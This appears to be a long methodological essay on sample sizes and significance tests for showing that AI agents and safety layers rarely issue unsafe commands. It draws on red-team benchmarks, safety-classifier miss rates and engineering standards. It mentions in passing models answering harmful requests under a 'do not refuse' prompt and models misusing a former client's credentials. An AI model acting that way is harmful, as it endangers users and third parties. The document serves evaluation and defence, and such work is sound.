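Aviation shows why a limit on a failure rate should take total use into account. Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that for a critical flight system, this rate means roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Because each aircraft has many critical systems, they don't consider the requirement unreasonable. The limit can also be looser if the alternative is bad. In their example of robotic surgery, human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

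### How far a clean result should change an opinion

An upper bound rules out high rates but doesn't compare the remaining ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses. The harm rate is p under the "elevated" hypothesis and r × p under the "acceptable" one, where r is usually 0.5. Kaur writes about prompts and harmful responses, but the arithmetic is the same for decisions and unsafe commands.

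The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it under the elevated hypothesis divided by the chance under the acceptable one:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − r × p)]ⁿ

In the running example, 300 decisions contain no unsafe commands about 4.9% of the time at a rate of 1% and 22% of the time at 0.5%, so the likelihood ratio of 1% to 0.5% is 0.22. An observer who gave the two rates even odds should now consider 0.5% about 4.5 times as likely as 1%. Kaur's example is a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a test with no unsafe commands has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, and the observer has hardly any reason to change their mind.

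To push the likelihood ratio down to a chosen threshold τ, the test needs

n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − r × p)], or about −ln τ ÷ (p × (1 − r))

Kaur arranges the results as a "claims ladder", with stronger claims further down. All the numbers are for clean results and r = 0.5:

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% upper bound, whatever it turns out to be | any n | any n | any n | any n |
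| Odds shift 2-fold towards the acceptable rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system at rate p passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 5% claim is the same calculation as the one for a clean test above.

How large a shift the tester needs depends on the cost of mistakes and on prior opinion. Kaur defines L as the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O₀ as the prior odds that the rate is elevated. Deployment then has the lower expected cost once the odds of an elevated rate have fallen to 1/L, which gives

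τ = 1 ÷ (L × O₀)

A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds needs τ = 0.01, the 100-fold shift.

The formula also works in the other direction. If N is the largest number of independent trials anyone can afford, a clean result reaches the threshold only when the elevated rate is above

p_min ≈ −ln τ ÷ (N × (1 − r))

With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 0.0014%. Below it, even finding no unsafe commands in the largest feasible test shifts the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur argues that for kinds of harm below the boundary, developers should stop building bigger test sets and rely on other evidence, but doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm falls there.

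With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result, with no harmful responses, provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with exactly one. Both results favour the acceptable hypothesis at that rate. The average number of harmful responses would be about five at the elevated rate and about 2.6 at the acceptable rate, so even one is fewer than expected at either rate. One harmful response counts against the system only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. It is weaker evidence than a clean result when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%, and stronger below that range. At 0.01%, it provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

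Kaur then extends the formula to active attempts to provoke harm. Suppose a campaign by skilled attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards the system being acceptable, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would if the unsafe-command rates were 0.1% for an unsafe system and 0.05% for an acceptable one. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, even five failed campaigns shift the odds by less than ninefold. These percentages are illustrative. To use the method, a tester has to try the campaign on a system known to be unsafe and estimate how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. A campaign of 100 linked attempts counts as one trial, not 100.

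### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur applies these numbers to eight widely used test suites. Kaur uses each suite's prompt count and assumes harm rates based on published estimates, so the audit assesses the size of the suites and not the safety of any model.

Seven of the eight benchmarks have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a harm rate of 1% would get a clean result, with no harmful responses, less than 5% of the time. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a model would get a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and 59% of the time on AdvBench's 520. At 0.01%, it would get a clean result on AdvBench 95% of the time. A clean AdvBench run supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about one in 174. Kaur recommends that developers publish that bound instead of only reporting that they found no harmful responses.

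Two of the eight suites don't measure harmful responses. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests used to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur acknowledges this and includes them because developers cite all eight to support the same kind of deployment claim. But SafetyBench, with 2,100 questions, is the largest suite in the audit, so its size determines the most that Kaur says current suites can support. A developer who cares about harmful actions should therefore give less weight to the ladder's result for existing suites at 0.1%.

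### How much the ladder depends on its assumptions

The choice of the acceptable rate matters a great deal in one direction and little in the other. The table gives the clean decisions needed for a tenfold shift against an elevated rate of 0.1%:

| Acceptable rate | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 2,558 |
| 0.05% | 4,602 |
| 0.09% | about 23,000 |

Even if the alternative is a perfect system, the number of decisions needed falls only by half compared with Kaur's choice of 0.05%. The lowest rate that is feasible to test also falls only by half, from 0.0014% to 0.0007%. Kaur's pessimism about very rare harms therefore doesn't depend on a convenient choice of r. But a clean run of 520 prompts is "uninformative" only in the narrow sense that it can't separate 0.01% from 0.005%. It still multiplies the odds of 0.01% relative to 1% by about 177, so the test was well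 worth running if 1% was a serious worry.

A more serious weakness is that the ladder shows how much a clean result is worth as evidence, but not how likely one is. When r = 0.5 and rates are low, an acceptable system produces the required clean result with a probability of about τ. For an elevated rate of 1%, the tenfold shift takes 458 decisions without an unsafe command. A system with a rate of 0.5% has only a 10% chance of achieving that, and a 1% chance of achieving the 100-fold shift. A developer with a merely acceptable system would almost never reach the bottom of the ladder, and would have to plan a larger test that allows some unsafe commands.

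The prior odds have as much influence as the data. For an elevated rate of 0.1% and L = 100, a tester who starts with even odds needs 9,204 clean decisions. If the tester considers the acceptable rate ten times as likely at the start, 4,602 are enough, and if 100 times as likely, the rule is to deploy without testing. A sceptic who considers the elevated rate ten times as likely needs 13,806. A developer could choose the prior to suit the available budget, as with the informative priors for a zero count. The rule also leaves out the harm from an acceptable system. With r = 0.5, that system still does half as much harm as one with the elevated rate, which may be far from acceptable in a large deployment.

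The harm rates are the least secure part of the audit. Kaur calls them "defensible rather than authoritative", and a tenfold change in the assumed rate changes the required suite size about tenfold, which is enough to make an adequate suite inadequate. It is also odd to assume a rate in order to decide whether a test can measure it. An agent developer can avoid this problem by replacing the elevated rate with a limit derived from deployment volume and severity. The developer then checks whether the test is large enough to support the claim that the rate is below that limit, which doesn't require an estimate of the true rate.

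The ceiling of 100,000 trials is also an assumption. It may be realistic for tests that people review by hand, but an agent in a fast simulation with automatic labelling could make millions of decisions. Raising the ceiling to ten million would lower the boundary by a factor of 100.

### Very low rates in safety engineering

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, with much lower rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy of the system would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

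Butler and Finelli found an exception. The testing time depends on how many inputs the system handles during a mission and how quickly a tester can run each one. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 31.7 years for one that receives an input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They thought this exception was of little use for aircraft, whose control software runs many times a second.

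Testing speed matters more for AI agents, some of which, including those of Rosenthal and of Joo and Kim, make a decision only every five or ten minutes. A simulation that ran ten decisions a second would take about 13 days to produce the 10.9 million decisions, all without an unsafe command, needed to show a rate of no more than one unsafe command a year. However, Butler and Finelli warn that the tester must also check whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it, so labelling millions of commands could well take longer than running the simulation.

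A developer can't multiply the miss rates of two safety layers without evidence that they miss different commands, and two reviewers built on similar models may well miss the same ones. Butler and Finelli also examined this shortcut for redundant programs. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail together, multiplication gives a failure rate of about three in a trillion, but only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that they describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than independence would predict. A test with no joint failures doesn't show that the versions are independent, because if joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely contain none.

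Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, they represent ignorance in such a way that after a failure-free time t₀, the chance of surviving a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The chance of surviving another t₀ is therefore one half. To have even odds of 10⁹ failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see 10⁹ failure-free hours. By the same formula, after 3,000 clean test decisions, the chance that an agent gets through its first day of 10,000 decisions without an unsafe command is 3,000 ÷ 13,000, or about 23%, even though the test supports an upper bound of 0.1% on the unsafe-command rate.

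Fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long tests. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that developers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures caused by that repair would give confidence that it hasn't. For an agent, changing the prompt or adding a rule after an unsafe command creates a new configuration, and its count of decisions without an unsafe command should start from zero.

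The limits in industrial standards are less extreme than those for aircraft. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, each level sets a limit on the average probability of failure per demand. According to exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved*, the standard derives its sample sizes for software tests from a Bernoulli model, which is the binomial model for a series of single trials. The formula gives these numbers of consecutive failure-free demands:

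| Level | Limit per demand | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A safety layer is much like such a function, with each proposed unsafe command as a demand, so these limits should be compared with its miss rate, not with the unsafe-command rate. Anthropic's classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, would not meet the limit for SIL 1. For functions that run continuously, the limits are per hour. SIL 4 then allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also states that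 very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that automated vehicles would have to be driven millions, if not billions, of miles to demonstrate their reliability. According to RAND, which published the work, the United States had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013 and 32,719 deaths, when Americans were driving nearly 3 trillion miles a year. To show that their injury rate is below the human one, automated vehicles would have to drive about 3.9 million miles without causing an injury. Showing the same for deaths would take about 275 million miles without causing one, or more than 12 years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour by a fleet of 100 cars. Similarly, a test of an agent that is far too short to show that the worst outcome is rare may be long enough for a more common, less severe one.

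### Prior evidence and formal proof

A developer usually knows something about a system before testing it, and other evidence can in principle replace some of the testing. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that engineers should treat confidence formally, because uncertainty about safety claims is inevitable and expert judgement will still play a part. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* applies cautious Bayesian reasoning to the probability that software contains no faults.

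A simple calculation shows how much such confidence can save. Suppose experts assign some probability to the claim that a configuration never executes an unsafe command. To be cautious, the tester puts all the remaining probability on rates just above the limit of 0.1%, where faults are hardest to detect. The number of clean decisions needed to make the tester 95% sure that the rate is below the limit is then:

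| Prior probability of a perfect configuration | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 80% | 1,558 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 95% | 0 |

A 50% prior probability that the system is perfect barely reduces the number of decisions needed from the standard 2,995. A 90% prior reduces it by three-quarters, but the experts then need good grounds for that confidence before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with a more demanding target. An observer can conclude after only 10³ hours of testing that the median time to failure is 10⁶ hours only if they essentially believed it from the start.

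They also doubted that the usual sources could justify such strong beliefs. A good record with earlier products helps only if the new one is similar, and there was no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Even if we generously assume that each project is an independent trial with the same chance of success, an observer who started out ignorant should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes out of n. After ten successes, that probability is 92%. A developer who replaces the model behind a safety layer must also ask whether the earlier record applies at all.

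Formal proof can offer more, but only for claims that someone can state exactly. If a developer proved that Joo and Kim's layer could never write a setpoint value outside the permitted range, testing millions of out-of-range commands would add little. The proof wouldn't cover a value within the range that was dangerous under the plant's current conditions. Littlewood and Strigini also object that a proof may contain errors, and that it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings rather than to the real thing. In 1993, they thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it couldn't yet do so for any.

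Combining a good record with a long clean test would raise confidence further, though in their view not dramatically. Their argument concerns extremely low rates, and testing can do more when the limit is less strict. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though it probably isn't practical in every case. Most limits for agents in the tables above can be tested directly, at least those that need no more than tens of thousands of decisions. For those, the simplest course is to run the test and reserve proof for unsafe commands that a rule can define and that would do too much damage to check only by sampling.

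## How many decisions it takes to show that one configuration is safer

Comparing two configurations takes far more decisions than bounding the rate of one. A developer needs 299 decisions without an unsafe command to show that a rate is below 1%, but about 4,670 decisions for each configuration to show that a safety layer cuts the rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculated the second figure for prompts and harmful responses. The comparison takes more decisions because both measured rates have sampling error and the difference between them is smaller than the rate without the layer.

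### Fisher's exact test on the running example

The agent in the running example executed 3 unsafe commands in 300 decisions without the layer and 0 in 300 with it. The usual significance test for such small counts is Fisher's exact test. It treats the total of 3 unsafe commands as fixed and calculates how likely each split between the two arms would be if the layer had no effect.

The first unsafe command falls in the arm without the layer with probability 300/600. That leaves 599 decisions, 299 of them in the same arm, so the second falls there with probability 299/599, and the third with probability 298/598. The chance that all three do is

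300/600 × 299/599 × 298/598 = 0.124

The same method gives the chance of every other split:

| Unsafe commands without the layer | Unsafe commands with the layer | Chance if the layer has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 37.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 37.6% |
| 0 | 3 | 12.4% |

The one-sided p-value is 0.124, but a developer can use it only if they decided before the test to look only for a reduction. The two-sided p-value, which also counts splits at least as lopsided in the other direction, is 0.249. Two-sided tests are the safer default because a layer can also do harm, for example by blocking a sensible command and leading the agent to try a worse one. A layer with no effect would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence that the layer works.

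### The difference and the ratio

A confidence interval shows how large the effect might be, which a p-value doesn't. The observed difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.9 points by Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two arms. The layer might therefore prevent almost 3 unsafe commands per 100 decisions, or it might add one per 250.

The textbook interval of −0.1 to 2.1 points is too narrow because the arm with no unsafe commands adds nothing to the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues warn that comparisons of two models inherit the weaknesses of the single-model formula, as this one does. With one more unsafe command in the arm without the layer, the textbook interval would exclude zero, but Fisher's test would still give a p-value of 0.12.

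All three unsafe commands occurred in the arm without the layer, so the observed ratio of the rate with the layer to the rate without it is 0. If the true ratio is r, each unsafe command has probability r/(1 + r) of occurring in the arm with the layer, and the probability that all three occur in the other arm is 1/(1 + r)³. Setting this to 2.5% gives r = 2.4. The 95% interval for the ratio therefore runs from 0 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with a layer that prevents every unsafe command and with one that more than doubles the rate.

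The inverse ratio is 3 divided by 0, which has no finite value. Some researchers avoid this problem by adding half an event to every cell of the table, a method called the Haldane–Anscombe correction. *Effects of Topical Steroids and Non‐Steroidal Anti‐Inflammatory Drugs on Gastrointestinal Bleeding*, a study in rats, used it because the control group had no events. In the running example, the correction turns 0 against 3 into 0.5 against 3.5, an apparent reduction of 86%. Adding a tenth of an event instead would give 97%. The data are the same in both cases, so a developer who advertises either figure is mostly reporting the effect of the constant.

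When both arms record zero unsafe commands, the ratio of their rates cannot be estimated. *Fragility Index, power, strength and robustness of findings in sports medicine*, which reanalysed surgical trials, left the ratio out in such cases. The continuity correction would still give a ratio of 0.1 for 0 of 300 without the layer and 0 of 3,000 with it, the same spurious tenfold improvement as dividing one upper bound by the other. *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* avoided continuity corrections in its own comparisons because they can cause large bias when groups are unequal. It used the difference in proportions, which remains valid with zero counts. For two arms with 0 of 300 each, the interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 1.3 percentage points. That rules out a large absolute difference, but the rate in one arm could still be ten times the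 rate in the other.

### The minimum number of unsafe commands

Fisher's test sets a floor on how many unsafe commands a comparison needs. If the arms are equal and the layer has no effect, each unsafe command is about equally likely to fall in either arm. The chance that all *k* of them fall in the arm without the layer is then about (1/2)ᵏ. With 300 decisions per arm, the exact values are:

| Unsafe commands without the layer, none with it | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
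|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.124 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.030 |

Significance at 5% therefore takes at least five unsafe commands in a one-sided test and six in a two-sided one, however many decisions are sampled. Three unsafe commands against none would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.25 even with a million decisions in each arm. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), one model showed the recorded behaviour in none of 240 runs on a prompt about a former client's credentials, and another showed it in 0.8%, or two runs. The p-value is 0.499, the lowest possible with only two events in total.

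Unsafe commands in the safer arm raise the floor:

| Unsafe commands with the layer | Needed without it, one-sided | Needed without it, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |

If the layer prevents every unsafe command, a two-sided test can show that it is safer only when the arm without it produces six or more. With an average of six, the count would fall short almost half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching six, the average has to be about 7.9. That takes about 790 decisions per arm if the rate without the layer is 1%, and about 7,900 if it is 0.1%.

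At a baseline rate of 1%, an arm of 300 decisions produces 3 unsafe commands on average, and the chance of six or more is about 8%. The developer in the running example would therefore have failed to show a benefit more than nine times in ten, even if the layer stopped every unsafe command. For a perfect layer to have an 80% chance of success with 300 decisions per arm, the baseline rate would have to be about 2.6%. At the 1% baseline, a one-sided test requires about 670 decisions per arm for an 80% chance of success, and with 300 the chance is 18%.

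Surgeons reached the same figures when they planned a trial of a technique to prevent a complication of cataract operations. According to *Effectiveness of intraoperative intraocular lens use on improving surgical safety*, a two-sided Fisher test with 80% power needed 131 patients per group to distinguish a complication rate of 6% from 0%, and 394 to distinguish 2% from 0%. At either size, the worse group would have an average of 7.9 complications. The surgeons recruited 131 patients per group because their resources were limited and the 6% comparison was their main question.

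Simulations in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) also show that statistical power depends on the number of rare events. When that number stayed fixed, adding ordinary cases did not improve the tests. The power of two common correlation tests, Pearson's and Kendall's, stayed at 0.5 to 0.6, and the power of two others settled between 0.8 and 0.9. So collecting more decisions helps a developer only because it produces more unsafe commands.

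### Alternatives to Fisher's test

Fisher's test is stricter than its stated 5% level, especially for rare events. Suppose the layer has no effect and the rate is 0.5% in both arms. With 300 decisions per arm, the two arms usually produce fewer than six unsafe commands in total, which is too few for any split between them to be significant. The test then gives a false positive about 0.2% of the time instead of 5%. This strictness also makes it less likely to detect a real difference.

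Fisher's test considers only the ways the observed total could be split between the two configurations. Other exact tests also allow for different totals, and *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) describes them as less restrictive. One of these, Boschloo's test, uses Fisher's p-value as a score and calculates how often an ineffective layer would score at least as low, whatever rate the two configurations share. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of how often coding agents use the skills available to them, applied Boschloo's test to every comparison and calculated the power for each hypothesis.

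Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, recommend Fisher's test for quick calculations and a test of the second kind for more power. When a strict guarantee isn't vital, they suggest the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the running example, mid-p halves the two-sided p-value to 0.12. With mid-p, a split of five unsafe commands to zero is also significant in a two-sided test, so the comparison needs about 670 decisions per arm instead of 790.

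No test is best for all rates and sample sizes, and tests on small counts can give odd results. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger with true rates of 40% and 90%, one exact test has 61.9% power with groups of 9 and 7, but adding one observation to the smaller group reduces the power to 53.7%. In another example, which compares 7 of 262 with 30 of 494, a common version of Fisher's test gives a p-value just below 0.05, but the matching 95% interval includes the possibility of no difference.

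These disagreements matter because a developer who sees five unsafe commands against none could get a significant result by changing the test. The developer should therefore name the test, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided, before collecting data. For a published safety claim, Fisher's test has the advantage of being easy to check by hand, but in this example it requires about 120 extra decisions per arm.

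### When the layer only reduces the rate

Most layers let some unsafe commands through. If the rates are p₁ without the layer and p₂ with it, the usual formula for the number of decisions per arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is 7.85. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) ÷ 0.005², or about 4,670.

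| Rate without the layer | Rate with the layer | Decisions per arm | Expected unsafe commands, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 1,060 | 11 and 1 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

The number of decisions needed depends on the expected number of unsafe commands across both arms, shown in the last column. Detecting a halving of a low rate takes about 70 expected unsafe commands, whatever the rate is. If r is the ratio of the two rates, the expected total needed is about 7.85 × [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]². This comes to about 12 for a tenfold reduction and about 640 for a reduction of one-fifth. From a baseline of 1%, detecting the one-fifth reduction would take about 35,000 decisions per arm.

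Kaur's audit shows that common test suites are far below these sizes. A one-sided test needs 3,679 prompts per arm to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. For that comparison, AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power, and HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. Even the largest suite in the audit, with 2,100 prompts, has 59.3%. Half the suites are large enough to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

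General advice about the size of AI evaluations can mislead here. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions under plausible assumptions, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. But an unsafe-command rate of 1% can't fall by 3 points, and 1,000 decisions per arm give only about a 25% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (Anthropic, 2024) notes that a power calculation may lead researchers to conclude that an evaluation isn't worth running on a particular pair of models, which would be sensible in this case.

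Testers with a fixed number of decisions can solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports 10 to 13 points for about 252 runs per model and condition. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-use agents leak private information, reports 11.7 points for 117 cases and 17.2 points for 50, but these two figures look too small. On the transformed scale used in the calculation, the detectable effect for two samples of 117 should be 2.8 × √(2/117), or 0.37. The paper reports 0.26, which is 2.8 ÷ √117, the correct calculation for comparing one sample with a known rate. Restoring the factor of 2 raises 11.7 points to about 16.

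### Where the formula fails

The sample-size formula treats the observed difference as normally distributed, which is reasonable when each arm should produce ten or more unsafe commands. With fewer, the formula can be badly wrong. For example, with a perfect layer, a 1% baseline and 300 decisions per arm, the same approximation gives 41% power, but Fisher's test has about 8%. The formula happens to be close in the row for 1% to 0.1%, even though the arm with the layer should produce only one unsafe command. Fisher's test needs about 1,090 decisions per arm there, instead of 1,060. For the rows that halve the rate, Fisher's test needs about 8% more decisions than the table shows.

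The rat study mentioned above shows how large the error can be. It reports that, by conventional calculations, about 8 rats per group would be enough to detect a bleeding rate of 37.5% against 0%. But with groups of 8 and no bleeding in one group, Fisher's test is significant only if at least five rats bleed in the other. At a rate of 37.5%, that happens about 14% of the time, rather than 80%.

To calculate power exactly, the tester lists every pair of counts that the two arms could produce, marks the pairs that give a significant result, and adds up their probabilities under the assumed rates. The *Fragility Index* study did this with the *Exact* package for the statistics program R. Simulation is more flexible. The tester draws two counts at random from the assumed rates, runs the planned test, and repeats this several thousand times. The share of significant results estimates the power.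 Kaur used 8,000 repetitions for each setting.

### PresenceBench's six failures against one

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models give better answers when they receive a description of the user's current state, such as low energy or poor focus. In one arm, the models also received a policy for how to adapt. Human raters checked whether answers met a minimum safety standard. An answer would fail, for example, if it told someone with stroke symptoms to wait until tomorrow. These are text answers, not agent commands, but the same arithmetic applies.

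With the policy, 6 of 72 answers failed, compared with 1 of 72 without any description of the user. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7. If the policy had no effect, at least six of the seven failures would fall in the policy arm by chance 5.8% of the time. Doubling this gives the published p-value of 0.116.

A single answer can change whether the difference is significant. If the raters had passed the one answer that failed in the arm without the policy, the policy arm would have had six failures against none, and the p-value would have fallen to 0.028. With that failure counted, the policy arm needed eight failures for significance.

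The sixfold ratio of unsafe answers has a denominator of one failure, so it doesn't establish that the policy makes unsafe answers six times as common. The test detected no difference, but that doesn't establish that the policy has no effect on safety. Its interval includes a rise of 15 points, which would be alarming in a product that gives health advice. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues draw neither conclusion and describe the imbalance as a reason for further study.

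They planned no power analysis in advance, so they reported none. This was better than calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, as *Capable but Careless* did for its main comparisons, because that figure largely restates the p-value. A follow-up does need a power calculation. If the true rates are 8.3% and 1.4%, the formula gives about 150 answers per arm. But differences that attract attention in small tests are often exaggerated, and if the true difference is half as large, a follow-up needs about 390 per arm.

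### Showing that a change does no harm

A developer may want to show that two configurations are about equally safe, for example before replacing human approval with a cheaper classifier or running the same model faster. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show this, because a very small test is likely to produce one even if the configurations aren't equally safe.

The developer has to state in advance the largest difference in rates that would be tolerable, called the margin. A non-inferiority test succeeds if the data rule out an increase in the new configuration's rate as large as the margin. An equivalence test must also rule out a decrease that large. The usual equivalence method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

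*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of 3 points. The study tested models that process each piece of text with a few of their many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Running fewer experts makes the models faster, but it led some to answer more harmful requests. SafeStart runs all the selected experts while the model processes the prompt and generates the first eight pieces of its answer, then runs fewer for the rest.

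The plain speed-up raised the share of harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 percentage points on 889 requests not used in the design, with a prompt that told the model not to refuse. With SafeStart, the share rose by 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points on the three models. The first two models met the non-inferiority criterion, but the third did not because the upper end of its interval was above 3 points. The number of requests also matters. In a separate test with 448 requests and a different way of skipping experts, a rise of 1.1 points failed to meet the criterion. SafeStart compared the same requests under both configurations, and such paired tests usually need fewer cases.

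The margin is the weak point of any such test, because a wide margin makes almost any change look harmless. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues disclose that they set theirs after the first two models had run, though they fixed the analysis of the 889 requests before generating any answers. They also had a practical reason not to set it much lower, since rerunning the original models with the requests in a different order changed the share of harmful answers by up to 2.75 points.

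A margin of 3 points may be tolerable when the original model answers 40% of harmful requests. For an agent whose unsafe-command rate is 1%, it would allow the rate to quadruple. If both configurations have a true rate p, the number of decisions per arm for a non-inferiority test with 80% power is about

n = 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

At an unsafe-command rate of 1%, a test with a margin of 3 percentage points needs about 140 decisions per arm, a margin of 1 point needs about 1,200, and a margin of half a point needs about 4,900. The last test is about as large as the one that detects a halving of the rate, because both have to detect a difference of half a point.

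Two configurations with no observed unsafe commands can also pass an equivalence test. With 0 unsafe commands in 300 decisions each, the 90% interval for the difference in their rates is about −0.9 to 0.9 percentage points, which supports equivalence within 1 point. But at 10,000 decisions a day, a difference of 0.9 points would mean 90 more unsafe commands a day with one configuration than with the other.

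### Several configurations at once

A developer with six configurations can compare 15 pairs. If all six are equally safe and the developer tests every pair at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than one in three when counts are large. The developer could then publish the one significant pair as a finding.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 15 pairs, the threshold for each test is 0.33%, which raises z₁ in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 2.94 and increases the number of decisions needed by about 80%. If the developer only compares each of five safety layers with one baseline, the threshold is 1% and the increase is about 50%.

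| Planned comparisons | Threshold for each | Decisions per arm, 1% to 0.5% | Decisions per arm, 1% to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 4,670 | 790 |
| Five against a baseline | 1% | 6,950 | 1,020 |
| All 15 pairs | 0.33% | 8,490 | 1,250 |

The last column rises more slowly because, when one arm has no unsafe commands, the minimum number the other arm needs to show a difference goes from six to eight and then ten. To detect a fall in the unsafe-command rate from 1% to 0.5%, six arms need about 51,000 decisions in total if the developer tests all pairs, and about 42,000 if the developer compares each layer only with the baseline.

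*Mind the GAP* applied Bonferroni to 18 comparisons, which set the significance threshold for each at 0.28%. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and never has less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. SafeStart used Holm's method for 21 tests. In PresenceBench, it raised the p-value for the safety difference from 0.116 to 0.579.

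Failing to correct for multiple tests matters most for borderline results. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* compares three models on ten prompts, in 30 tests, without this correction. One difference, between 4.1% and 9.3%, has a p-value of 0.016, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017 for 30 tests. The third model differs from the others by 25 points or more, and the p-values for those differences are so small that they would remain significant after any correction.

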